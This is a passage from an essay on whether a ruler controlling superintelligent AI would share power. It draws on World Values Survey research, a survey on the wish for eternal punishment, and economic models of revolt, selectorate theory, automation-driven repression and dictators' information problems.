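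A ruler who believed that people have a right to govern themselves would still have a reason to give up power, however good the AI was. The king of Bhutan may have believed this, but he also thought democracy would make his country safer, so we can't tell from his abdication whether he would have stepped down without that second belief.

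## Value surveys and the effect of security

Material security may be one source of the principles that would lead a ruler to give up power. Inglehart and Welzel, in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, argue that people who grow up taking their survival for granted care more about self-expression, free choice and a say in government. If they are right, abundance changes people's values, but mostly the values of those who are still young when it arrives.

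### How security might change values

Inglehart argues in *Cultural Evolution* that when people doubt they will survive, they tend to unite behind a strong leader and turn against outsiders, which he calls the Authoritarian Reflex. After the Second World War, children in Western Europe, North America, Japan and Australia grew up with fast economic growth, welfare states and no war between major powers. As adults, they cared less about order and conformity and more about choosing how to live, and they were more tolerant of people who lived differently.

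Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, credit changes in values not only to security but also to jobs that call for independent judgement, which full automation would remove. Further change would then depend on security alone, and security would grow only if citizens received enough of the new wealth and could count on keeping it. Citizens of an automated autocracy might live comfortably and still feel insecure, because the ruler could take those comforts away, as Kuwait's government did to people whose citizenship it revoked.

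### What the World Values Survey measures

The main evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has surveyed national samples in more than 100 countries since 1981, in waves several years apart. When researchers group questions whose answers tend to go together, they keep finding two broad dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression.

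Welzel later built a more focused index of what he calls emancipative values. The appendix to Welzel (2021), in *Why the Future is Democratic*, shows how he calculates it from 12 items in four groups:

| Part | Subject | Answers that score highest |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Qualities that children should learn | Independence and imagination, but not obedience |
| Equality | Women in jobs, politics and education | Women should have the same opportunities as men |
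| Choice | Homosexuality, abortion and divorce | All three are always justifiable |
| Voice | The most important aims for the country | Free speech and more say for ordinary people |

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the index is their average. Someone who chooses independence and imagination but also obedience gets 0.67 for autonomy.

Only the last part, voice, is directly about sharing power. A person with full marks on the first three parts and zero on voice would score 0.75, well above Welzel's Western average of 0.60. An autocrat could sincerely hold such values and let his citizens divorce, send their daughters to university and live openly as gay couples, without ever holding an election. A high score is therefore better evidence that someone favours personal freedom than that he would share power.

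### How values relate to democracy

Countries keep their relative positions from one survey wave to the next, with a correlation of 0.95 on the survival and self-expression dimension. Rich countries score higher than poor ones, and higher-scoring countries are usually more democratic.

Welzel also finds that in 1980 Argentina, Chile, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland, the Philippines, South Africa and Uruguay were more autocratic than their people's values would predict. All of them later became democracies, and he concludes that regimes tend to change when they no longer fit the culture.

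The values he uses for this test date from 1970, before the survey existed, so he estimated them from later interviews. He assumed that people born in a given year had held much the same values when they were younger. His estimates closely match the surveys where both exist, but the 1970 estimates can't be checked this way. Several of these regimes also fell for reasons that had little to do with values, including Galtieri's Falklands War, Pinochet's lost plebiscite and the collapse of Soviet power in Eastern Europe. Values may have influenced what replaced those regimes more than when they fell.

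Inglehart and Welzel conclude that values affect institutions more than institutions affect values. But values bring democracy mainly through pressure from citizens, and a ruler with obedient machines could ignore that pressure even if every citizen had the maximum score of 1.

### Generational replacement

In 1970 Inglehart surveyed six West European countries and sorted people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and postmaterialists, who put autonomy and self-expression first. He reports in *Changing values among western publics* that materialists outnumbered postmaterialists 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or older, but postmaterialists were slightly more numerous among those born after World War II.

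When young people value freedom more than older people do, age itself does not seem to be the cause. Inglehart and Welzel followed people born in the same years through successive surveys and found that they did not become more survival-oriented as they got older. Young and old also gave similar answers in poor countries that had seen little growth.

A population's values therefore change mainly because old people die and younger people with different values replace them. Welzel estimates that values settle at about age 25. He allows for a later drift of 0.002 a year on his index for a population at the Western average, and proportionally less for those with lower scores. Over 20 years that comes to 0.04, or 0.02 in a country that scores 0.30. He took the figure from changes in national averages, which include the effect of generational replacement, so a typical person's values may drift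 even less.

Longer lives would slow this process. In a population with equal numbers at every age, where everyone lives to 85, people who turned 18 in the past 30 years make up about 45% of adults. If everyone lived to 150, they would make up about 23%. A superintelligence that stopped ageing would keep older generations, and their values, in the population for much longer.

### Whether the shift is continuing

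In the main article, Welzel reports that emancipative values are rising in most places with survey data. Rulers in China and Russia promote nationalist accounts of what it means to be modern, but he finds that such efforts only slow the rise. He also rejects the claim that people are giving up on democracy. Between the mid-1990s and 2017–20, support for democracy fell in 15 countries and rose in 27, and the global average stayed at about 75%. *The 'democracy falling' narrative* (Puranen, Brunkert and colleagues, 2025) looked for a reactionary shift in public opinion that could explain the success of right-wing populists in the European Union, and did not find one.

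Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, give a less hopeful account. They compared how 406,185 people in 76 countries answered 40 questions between 1981 and 2022, and found that countries' values had grown further apart, most of all on tolerance and obedience. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average answers became more emancipative in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of people who thought children should learn obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The divergence slowed in the later waves.

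Jackson and Medvedev use Canada and Hong Kong to argue that wealth has different effects in different regions. Income per head in both places doubled from about $25,000 to $50,000 between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. But each score rose by about half, and Hong Kong ended up close to where Canada had been 20 years earlier. The example fits Welzel's view that countries are moving in the same direction at different speeds at least as well as the view that they are on different paths, although Pakistan is harder for Welzel to explain.

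The shift can also reverse. Inglehart and Welzel say this happened in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain during the Great Depression, and in most of the former Soviet Union during the 1990s. Inglehart blamed a more recent reversal in rich countries on growing inequality. A new wave of the survey, scheduled for 2024–2026 according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page, should show whether that reversal has lasted.

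### An ageing ruler

If the theory is right, abundance is unlikely to change a ruler who is already old when he gains a superintelligence. Xi Jinping, who was born in 1953, spent much of his youth in a poor village during the Cultural Revolution and turned 25 in 1978. Abundance in his seventies or eighties would come long after his formative years. It might produce a more freedom-loving generation of Chinese citizens, but they would change the government only if they could replace or pressure him.

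A younger ruler might have grown up secure, but in some prominent cases that has not been enough to bring political liberalization. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, and he has kept North Korea's prison camps since he took over in 2011. Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, grew up in one of the world's richest families. He has widened personal freedom while jailing people who campaigned for it. Two cases cannot refute a theory about whole populations, and neither man necessarily felt secure, since children of ruling families may learn early how dangerous it is to lose power.

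To find out whether adults change when they become richer, researchers have to follow the same people over time. The World Values Survey normally interviews new people in each wave. In the Netherlands, however, Mark Boukes has included a group whose answers he can compare across 2012, 2020 and 2026 (project page, *World Value Survey*), though few of them will have become suddenly rich.

Lottery winners provide a better test, because chance decides who gets the money. *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (Powdthavee and Oswald, 2014) followed winners in a British household survey. Winners became more likely to support the political right and less egalitarian, and bigger prizes had a larger effect. Most of the prizes were modest, and the findings concern attitudes to sharing wealth more than attitudes to free speech or elections. Still, the study counts against the idea that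 money alone makes an adult want to share more.

Older people sometimes change their minds when those around them do. Inglehart describes how tolerance of gay people spread slowly at first, as younger generations replaced older ones, then much faster once it became the dominant view in rich countries and pressure to conform began to favour it. By 2015 most of the US Supreme Court supported same-sex marriage, and Inglehart thinks even elderly judges wanted to be on the right side of history. A ruler may want that too, but he can choose his company and control what newspapers print, so he will feel less pressure to conform than a judge in a free country.

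### From citizens' values to rulers' personalities

Surveys of citizens provide some evidence about their rulers' values. Inglehart and Welzel find that nationality predicts values better than education, income or sex. University-educated Americans, for example, hold values closer to those of less-educated Americans than to those of educated Europeans. A ruler probably shares some of his compatriots' outlook too. But a national average is a poor guide to one person's values, and rulers are not a random sample of citizens. Their interests also differ, since a ruler may lose everything he has through free elections, while a citizen gains a vote.

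Davidson's argument that people who seize power are unusually likely to have dark traits is about this kind of selection. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues define fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win. They think the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strongly elevated dark traits, and they name Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot.

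Several of these men held their convictions long before they had power to protect. Hitler set out his racial theories in 1925, eight years before he became chancellor, and Lenin called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. This is evidence against the view that rulers are cruel mainly because they fear being overthrown. If Hitler's rule had been secure, he would have had one less reason to kill, but he would still have hated Jews.

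We remember these four because of how many people died under them, so we can learn little from them about the typical autocrat. Historians also have to infer their personalities from the same conduct that the personalities are supposed to explain.

*The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros, 2020) used a broader sample, comparing experts' ratings of autocratic leaders with ratings of other politicians who had run for office around the world. The autocrats scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. But the experts knew how each leader governed, and may have rated people more harshly if they disliked their politics. The sample also leaves out rulers who never face an election, such as the Gulf monarchs and the leaders of China.

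Even if people with severe dark traits are much more likely to gain power, most rulers need not be malevolent. Suppose 2% of people have such traits and are ten times as likely as others to gain power. They would make up about 17% of rulers, since 0.02 × 10 ÷ (0.02 × 10 + 0.98) = 0.17. If they were 50 times as likely, they would make up about half. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it must vary with how rulers gain power. Althaus and colleagues observe that most fanatical rulers came to power through violent coups or revolutions.

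### The survey on eternal punishment

A ruler without dark traits could still hold values that would be terrible if a superintelligence carried them out. One such value is the wish to punish evil people forever. Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about it and based their results on the 1,084 who passed quality checks.

One statement read: "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", and went on to specify extreme suffering forever for all evil people. Because people often agree with such statements carelessly, the researchers counted a respondent as a consistent endorser only if he or she met three conditions:

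- agreed with the statement, by choosing at least 5 on a 7-point scale
- chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain
- said that at least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever

Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three criteria, compared with 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The figures were slightly lower for two similar statements about creating a system to inflict such pain.

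The combined measure gives a much lower figure. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. Someone clicking at random would have about a 4% chance of meeting all three, since three of the seven points on the first scale count as agreement, "Forever" was one of 11 options, and almost any position on the percentage slider was high enough. Random clicking therefore cannot explain most of the 10.5%.

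The quality of the data is still in dispute. A critic noticed a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. The table included nearly everyone who took the survey. Among those who passed the survey's checks, the most punitive quarter gave answers of 10% or more. But if so many Chinese participants answered carelessly, the remaining answers were probably less reliable than the American and British ones. Pakistan's were less reliable still, because only 13% of participants there passed the checks.

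Althaus and colleagues replied that the share of consistent endorsers hardly changed when they dropped the attention checks, or when they applied stricter rules that left 748 people. This is good evidence against random clicking, but weaker evidence against the possibility that some people tend to agree with whatever they read or, as the researchers themselves suggest, treated the questions as a chance to boo evil people. The samples were also not representative. With an average of about 180 people per country, a result of 20% has a margin of error of roughly 6 points even before allowing for these problems.

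The differences between countries are therefore weak evidence, but the finding that some people in every country endorsed eternal torture is harder to dismiss. The answers also did not follow wealth. Pakistan, by far the poorest of the six countries, was in the lower group, while Saudi Arabia, which is much richer, was in the higher one. At least one in ten American and British respondents consistently expressed this wish, so growing up in a rich, secure country does not seem to rid everyone of it.

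Agreement with the statement about hell was moderately correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). If sadistic or fanatical people are more likely to become autocrats, the wish may be more common among autocrats than among their citizens. Most respondents would presumably recoil from torturing anyone themselves. But Althaus and colleagues warn that a powerful enough AI could make acting on such a preference as quick and abstract as answering a survey question, so a ruler would not have to watch the torture or find people willing to carry it out.

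## Models of why rulers share power, and what automation changes

Even a ruler whose values never change may share power if refusing would leave him worse off. Economists and political scientists have modelled three ways this could happen: citizens could revolt, an enemy army could invade, or his own supporters could desert him. In each case the ruler needs other people to work, fight or govern for him, and AI might do these things instead.

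### Conceding power to prevent a revolt

*Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets and democracy in the far future, explains a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite sets taxes and benefits and a poor majority can revolt. When a revolt looks likely, the elite would rather pay the poor than risk losing everything. But the threat comes and goes, and the poor know that the payments will stop once it has passed, so they have reason to revolt while they can. Giving them the vote solves this problem, because they can then set taxes themselves and the elite cannot easily take the vote back without a coup.

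Suppose the elite can pay the poor at most 10 a year, and the poor value a revolt at 50 and money next year at 90% of money now. The elite pay only when revolt is possible. If it is possible now but in only one year in ten afterwards, the poor can expect 10 now and an average of 1 a year later. That is worth 10 + 9 = 19 to them, so they revolt. With the vote they would get 10 every year, which is worth 100, so they would accept it instead of revolting. If revolt were possible in six years out of ten, the payments alone would be worth 10 + 54 = 64, and the poor would accept them without the vote. The model predicts democracy where the threat of revolt is serious but temporary, the elite's promises are not believable, and repression would be worse for the elite than sharing power.

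A ruler whose machines could defeat any revolt would not need to offer money or votes. AI might also make rulers' promises credible. Goldstein and Salib discuss agreements that AI systems would enforce, which could be very strong and long-lasting. A ruler who still feared a revolt could use such an agreement to guarantee benefits permanently, and citizens might then accept the money without the vote.

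The historical evidence for the model is mixed. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites research showing that between 1820 and 1938, European governments extended the vote when the threat of revolution was higher. It also describes how the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party he was competing with for workers' support. Workers got better material provision instead of political power. But in *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of citizens was the main cause of democracy, partly because heavily armed populations are no more likely to have it. Gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat, since strikes and crowds can bring down a government too, but Treisman also found that the threat of revolution explained only about 5% of democratizations.

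Acemoglu and Robinson also think that industry made elites less afraid of voters, partly because factories are harder to seize than land and factory owners gain from schools that train their workers. Full automation would end that gain. It would also leave most people living on benefits, which would give them a strong reason to vote for higher taxes on whoever owned the AI. Democracy would therefore threaten the elite more, and refusing it would be less risky for them.

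### Votes in exchange for soldiers

Von Knebel thinks rulers were more afraid of foreign armies than of their own citizens. For much of modern history, a state needed a mass army to win a major war, and rulers found it easier to raise one when they offered political rights in return. They could have promised money instead, but soldiers had no way to enforce that promise after the war. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers asked for the vote too. Von Knebel notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars.

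This timing does not prove that rulers were striking a bargain. In Germany, for example, women got the vote from the new government that replaced the monarchy after defeat in 1918. Some rulers also did not have to bargain. The Soviet Union fought the Second World War with one of the largest armies in history and never gave its soldiers a free election. The model applies only where a state faces a dangerous enemy, needs large numbers of willing soldiers, and cannot get them by force or propaganda alone.

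Armed drones and robots would remove the need for willing soldiers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives the example of Japan's samurai, highly skilled swordsmen who were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and lost their place in society once the state could fight without them. Rifles made peasants more valuable to the state, but automated weapons would replace skilled and conscripted soldiers alike. A ruler with no foreign rivals would not need an army for defence anyway.

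### Paying the people who keep a ruler in office

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out selectorate theory in 2003. They assume that leaders want to stay in power and examine whose support they need to do so. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support is enough to keep him in office. Both groups are large in a democracy and small in a traditional monarchy, where the selectorate might be the nobility and the winning coalition just over half of it. Many autocracies have a large selectorate, such as all the voters in a sham election, but a small winning coalition of generals and officials.

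A ruler with $1 billion to spend could give $1 million each to 1,000 generals and officials, or build hospitals that might be worth $100 to every citizen, including the generals and officials. If he depends on the generals and officials for support, he will give them the cash. A leader who depends on 20 million voters could give each of them only $50, so hospitals are the better way to win their support. The theory explains why selfish leaders in democracies provide things that benefit everyone.

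In Belgium, King Leopold II had to work with a parliament, which widened the vote during his reign. In the Congo, which he ruled as a personal possession from 1885 to 1908, nobody could remove him, and his agents killed and mutilated people who failed to collect enough rubber. Leopold badly needed Congolese labour, but this gave the Congolese little protection because his soldiers could force them to work. Citizens therefore gain power from their work only if they can withhold it.

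*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes loyal automated armies and bureaucracies. With these, the winning coalition might shrink to the ruler himself, or to a party committee that jointly controlled the AI. Generals would lose their influence, and therefore their bribes. Selectorate theory explains only the spending a ruler needs to stay in office, so it could no longer predict how he would treat anyone else.

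### Illustration: a strike before and after automation

In an example with invented numbers, total output is 100, and a ruler who shares power would lose the equivalent of 30, because voters would tax him and adopt policies he dislikes. Citizens produce 60 of that output, so he would lose 60 in a general strike. If he expects a strike unless he shares power, he gives up 30 to avoid losing 60. He would also share power if he thought a strike was more likely than not, since a 50% chance of losing 60 is an expected loss of 30.

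After automation, citizens produce 2% of output, and the ruler would lose 2 in a general strike. Even if he is certain that they will strike, he won't give up 30 to avoid losing 2.

By contrast, growth shrinks the share of output it takes to meet everyone's material needs. Suppose decent food, housing and medicine for everyone cost 40% of output today. If output grows a thousandfold, the same provision costs 0.04%, and a standard of living ten times as high costs 0.4%.

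| Share of total output | Today | After automation and growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sharing power | 30% | 30% |
| Cost of a general strike | 60% | 2% |
| Cost of decent provision for everyone | 40% | 0.04% |

Today the ruler would lose 30 by sharing power and 40 by providing for everyone, so he would rather share power to avert the strike. After automation, even a completely selfish ruler would provide for everyone if that prevented a strike, because he would lose 0.04 by providing and 2 from a strike. He still would not share power. If citizens then stopped producing anything, he would no longer have a selfish reason to provide for them, but he would still do it if he cared about them even very slightly. Von Knebel suggests that autocracies that provide for their citizens this way might be the most stable, since they would have some of the popular support that has helped democracies.

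The 30 is the number most open to dispute. If the ruler lost only money by sharing power, vast growth would make the loss easy to bear, much as Lipset expected of rich elites. But he would also lose control over what his country does, and more money would not make up for that if control is what he wants.

### Whether a threatened elite would pay or repress

The illustration leaves out repression, which might be cheaper still. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model a state that serves the owners of capital and faces workers who may revolt. Each worker must guess whether enough others will join for the revolt to succeed. In the simplest version, the chance that the regime survives is

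labour income ÷ (β × capital income)

where β measures how rewarding it would be to take part in a successful revolt. Automation shifts income from labour to capital, which makes the regime less likely to survive. Workers have lower wages to lose by revolting and more capital to seize.

The state can respond to the threat of revolt by limiting automation, taxing incomes to fund public services that rebels would lose, or using repression. If it can only limit automation, it chooses the level that maximizes total wages. Taxes let it automate more, but they have to rise as automation proceeds. In the main version of the model, the tax rate approaches 50% as the economy becomes fully automated, and some risk of revolt remains. Repression costs a fixed share of output however much the state automates, so as capital accumulates, the state eventually turns to repression unless the threat of revolt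 is very weak or repression is very expensive.

Suppose repression costs 10% of output and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt. In a fully automated economy, capital owners who repress would keep 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of output on average. If they shared output through taxes and public services instead, they would keep at most half, so they would prefer repression. Once there is enough capital, they would also gain from overthrowing a democracy if voters could tax them at more than 14.5% (100% minus 85.5%). Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI may make repression cheaper, which would strengthen both results. The results also hold when firms can create new kinds of work for people.

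In this model, keeping citizens content costs half of output, while in the illustration decent provision costs almost nothing, because the payments serve different purposes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the rewards of a revolt grow with the income from capital, so as the country gets richer, a ruler must pay more to buy off a revolt. A ruler who only wants his citizens to live decently can pay a fixed amount, which becomes trivial. Citizens may therefore be worse off under a ruler who thinks they could still overthrow him than under one who doesn't.

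The model assumes that capital owners do not care about workers, so it cannot show what a mildly kind ruler would do. Real governments have also responded to workers in more varied ways than the model suggests. The state repressed Mexican miners who feared that machines would replace them, but after the American coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, the authorities found new ways to compensate workers.

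### What citizens could lose

Several writers on AI have applied this reasoning to whole societies. Von Knebel argues that democracies spread because they had advantages in war, innovation and decision-making, and that AI could give autocracies the same advantages. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only about the last 200. If it spread because industrial states needed educated workers and mass armies, it may decline when states no longer need them. But two centuries is a short record, and democracy may also have spread for cultural reasons that would outlast that need.

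The "intelligence curse" is the idea that governments and companies will stop investing in people once their revenue comes from AI. They now pay for schools, roads and reliable courts partly because these make people more productive, but data centres would then give them a better return. Carvalho predicts that elites would have no incentive to support a universal basic income and would have reason to undo reforms such as public education. He writes that, at the extreme, elites might see no reason for the masses to exist, though he presents this as an unlikely catastrophe.

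These arguments show only that rulers would lose an incentive to help people, not that they would gain one to harm them. Rulers with similar incentives have also behaved very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, but Oman's sultan, who had faced a serious rebellion, greatly reduced child mortality, while most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed poor. If the rebellion explains the sultan's spending, a ruler who could not be overthrown would lack that motive, but could copy the policy with a far smaller share of his resources.

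Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose influence over the economy, as in the illustration. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though their country's output is enormous, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The figure of 0.04% for decent provision could then be too low, since keeping some fields and power stations for people would cost much more if the AI economy could use all of them very profitably.

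Kulveit and colleagues think competition would drive this process, since companies and states that kept relying on people would fall behind. A ruler without rivals would not face that pressure. If he wanted to, he could set aside farmland and power for his citizens and still be the richest person in the world, whereas competing governments might feel unable to do so.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for saying little about conflict and for assuming that AI-enhanced security forces would hold off a revolution. It predicts that AI will divide citizens among themselves. People whose jobs or businesses depended on AI might form an "AI-loyalist" bloc and defend the new order against everyone else. Such divisions would matter most before automation was complete, while strikes could still do damage. Citizens who waited might be too late to bargain. Moon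 and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, describe theories in which people who have given up too many decisions lose the skills, institutions and political standing they would need to take those decisions back.

The owners of AI might still need people as customers. Saint-Paul (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchiy*, models an economy in which AI replaces skilled workers and the middle class disappears. Oligarchs hold all the political power, but their firms fail if nobody buys what they make. Saint-Paul asks whether they would then pay everyone a basic income or block AI to preserve a middle class. Needing customers gives selfish oligarchs a reason to support other people's incomes, but only if they earn their wealth by selling to the public. A ruler who owned the mines, factories and robots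 could order what he wanted directly. Needing customers also wouldn't give oligarchs a reason to let them vote.

### Whether a secure ruler would still repress

In the models, rulers repress to stay in power, which supports the hope that a completely secure ruler would repress less. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson accepts that people with dark traits often mistreat others as a means to an end, and that a world leader with very advanced technology and abundance would have less reason to. Alexander's similar argument about Xi and the Uyghurs extends to speech. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the Chinese Communist Party, most protests would be harmless. Small drones could stop anyone who turned violent, so the police would not have to search for disloyal opinions beforehand.

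The argument works only if the ruler would stay secure after he stopped repressing people. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model he would not, because repression keeps the risk of revolt low. If AI could defeat any uprising after it began, he could let people organise, but if he relied on AI to watch everyone and arrest organisers early, he would have to continue the repression.

Making a ruler secure also doesn't remove ideological motives such as Hitler's. After the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, they barred girls from secondary school, even though schoolgirls were no threat to the regime and the ban made it harder to win the foreign recognition the Taliban wanted. A ruler with such beliefs would be better able to act on them once nobody could overthrow him.

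Even when a ruling party is safe from its citizens, its leaders can all fear each other. Whoever gained sole control of the AI could dispose of the others at once, so the leaders would have good reason to spy on each other and purge anyone who seemed disloyal. In the past, a losing faction might have appealed to the public for help, and some rulers widened the vote to gain an advantage over rivals, but this would be pointless if the public had no means of helping. The fear might end once one person had complete control or the AI enforced an agreement among the leaders, but many people could suffer before then.

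Finally, AI would make repression easier as well as less necessary. Suppose that a ruler today would lose 5 units of value by silencing a critic and expects to lose 3 by leaving him alone, so he leaves him alone. If AI cuts the first loss to 0.001 and the second to 0.03, he silences the critic. The critic is worse off even though he has become a hundred times less dangerous. A ruler who expected to reign for a thousand years might take even tiny risks seriously, because he would have so much to lose. He would leave critics alone only if he saw no danger in them at all or had another reason to hold back, such as a dislike of cruelty or a wish to be admired.

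Automation could make repression more precise as well as cheaper. Police who cannot tell which of 1,000 people is plotting may arrest them all, while a ruler with good surveillance could arrest only the plotter. The other 999 would be better off, at least if the ruler cared only about plots.

The security argument is therefore strongest for freedoms that a ruler neither fears nor objects to, which might include travel, music, business and most private life. It less clearly applies to political speech.

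### Whether liberal institutions would stay useful

Goldstein and Salib disagree with much of this pessimism. They argue that markets and democracy would remain the best way to run a society with very advanced AI, and that the arguments for them may become stronger.

Goldstein and Salib favor markets partly because people often cannot describe what they want but reveal it when they choose between goods at different prices. An AI planner could process far more data than Soviet planners could, but it would still need people to make those choices. Their argument for democracy draws partly on selectorate theory, since a leader who needs a majority has reason to provide public goods however rich the country becomes. Voters can also remove a bad government peacefully if they can tell that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy would be best. Goldstein and Salib think this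 will matter more in future, when a long-lived dictator could keep a bad policy in place for centuries.

They also reject comparing AI economies to rentier states, because Beblawi's definition excludes states that live on rents produced at home, however large. If citizens owned AI systems and paid tax on the earnings, they could threaten to withhold the tax, much as workers can threaten to strike. If one company owned all the AI, voters could break it up or take it over. Broad redistribution would spread ownership, because people could use the money to buy shares in AI.

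This is a good reply to the claim that AI must destroy existing democracies, and Norway's experience with oil supports it. It gives less reason to expect an autocracy to liberalize. Goldstein and Salib's argument starts from free elections and private ownership, and they acknowledge that rentier states differ because they own the source of their income and do not need to win elections to collect it. An autocrat with a superintelligence would be in the same position as those states.

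Goldstein and Salib question whether rulers would become safe from revolt, because new technology might give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and AI agents with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) likewise predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because hackers and AI agents can attack them from anywhere. These are reasons to doubt that any autocrat would become as secure as the scenario assumes, but weaker reasons to expect him to share power. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a stronger threat of revolt favours repression. A ruler who feared that any citizen might build a devastating weapon could put the whole population under surveillance.

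Some liberal institutions could still be useful to a secure autocrat. If he wanted to please his citizens, markets would help him learn what they liked, so he might let people choose their own homes, purchases and occupations. Elections would be less useful to him, since one of their main purposes is to let citizens remove a ruler who governs badly. His AI could find mistakes in his policies without elections. But if his goals were mistaken, an AI built to carry them out would still do so, and citizens could not vote to stop him.

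## Models of the dictator's information problem

Rulers can correct a mistake only if they find out about it, and autocrats often do not. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's communist ruler, addressed a crowd in Bucharest expecting cheers, but people jeered, and the video shows his shock. He and his wife were dead within four days. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, add Hosni Mubarak, who seemed unaware of his unpopularity the day before he lost power in Egypt, and Vladimir Putin, who apparently relied on poor intelligence when he invaded Ukraine in 2022.

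Economists and political scientists have modelled why dictators are poorly informed, and an accurate, loyal AI would remove most of the causes they describe. Citizens would gain if their ruler made fewer disastrous mistakes. But repression has also had the drawback of keeping rulers ignorant, and such an AI would remove that drawback.

### Why citizens hide what they think

In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma. Repression makes people hide their views, so the ruler cannot tell how much opposition he faces. Wintrobe concluded that dictators have more to fear as they become more powerful.

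In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) explains how hidden opinions can lead to revolutions that nobody expects. In his model, a citizen who dislikes the government weighs the discomfort of pretending to support it, which Kuran calls preference falsification, against the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public. Joining the opposition becomes more rewarding as it grows, so each citizen will switch sides once it reaches a certain size. Those who dislike the government most switch first.

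Suppose 100 citizens all hate their ruler. One will protest alone, another will join if he sees one protester, a third will join if he sees two, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. Now suppose the second citizen is slightly more cautious and waits until he sees two protesters. Only one person protests, and the ruler looks secure. If everyone answered an opinion poll honestly, it would find 100% opposition in both cases, so even a ruler who knew what people thought could be wrong about what they would do.

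Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. In spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the shah would survive. In June, the shah still thought the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe. Kuran also suggests that victorious revolutionaries repress people partly because they remember how quickly the last government's support collapsed.

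### Why rulers pick less able subordinates

A ruler who cannot trust public opinion depends on ministers and intelligence chiefs, but able ones are dangerous to him. Egorov and Sonin first modelled this problem about 20 years ago, and their survey includes a simple version of the model.

A ruler faces a plot that may be weak or strong and relies on a deputy to tell him which. An able deputy recognises weak plots, so the ruler does not spend resources fighting them, while a less able one often raises false alarms. A weak plot always fails, but a strong one succeeds if the deputy joins it, and the overthrown ruler then cannot punish him.

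When an able deputy thinks a plot is strong, he is probably right, so he can join it fairly safely. A less able deputy has to worry that he has misjudged a weak plot and that the ruler will punish him when it fails. He therefore wants a larger bribe. The smallest bribe for which a deputy will betray the ruler is

θ ÷ (1 − θ) × c × (1 − λ)

where θ is the chance that a plot is weak, c is the punishment for joining a failed plot, and λ is the deputy's chance of recognising a weak plot. If weak and strong plots are equally likely and the punishment is 10, a deputy who recognises 90% of weak plots will change sides for 1. One who recognises only 20% will hold out for 8. A ruler who is afraid of losing power may prefer the second man, even though he gives worse advice.

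The evidence from China is mixed. Egorov and Sonin cite research by Bai and Zhou, who found that Mao Zedong's purges during the Cultural Revolution removed the most competent members of the elite. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found that the party avoided the problem after Mao by rotating and promoting officials within its ranks, while Shih, Adolph and Liu found that nepotism mattered a great deal at the very top in the same period.

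The problem can also get worse over time. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, argue that repression makes a ruler safer now but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he puts more weight on loyalty, gets worse advice and makes bigger mistakes. This is a plausible account of Putin's decision, but the theory cannot predict when a ruler will make such a mistake. A co-author of the original paper called its model a "toy model" in The Moscow Times and warned that such models are often impractical for precise forecasts (*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, 2013).

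### When the ruler has to gamble

Wintrobe's dilemma leaves out the fact that secret police also stop revolts. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues include both this effect and Wintrobe's in a game between a ruler and an opposition (*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, 2026).

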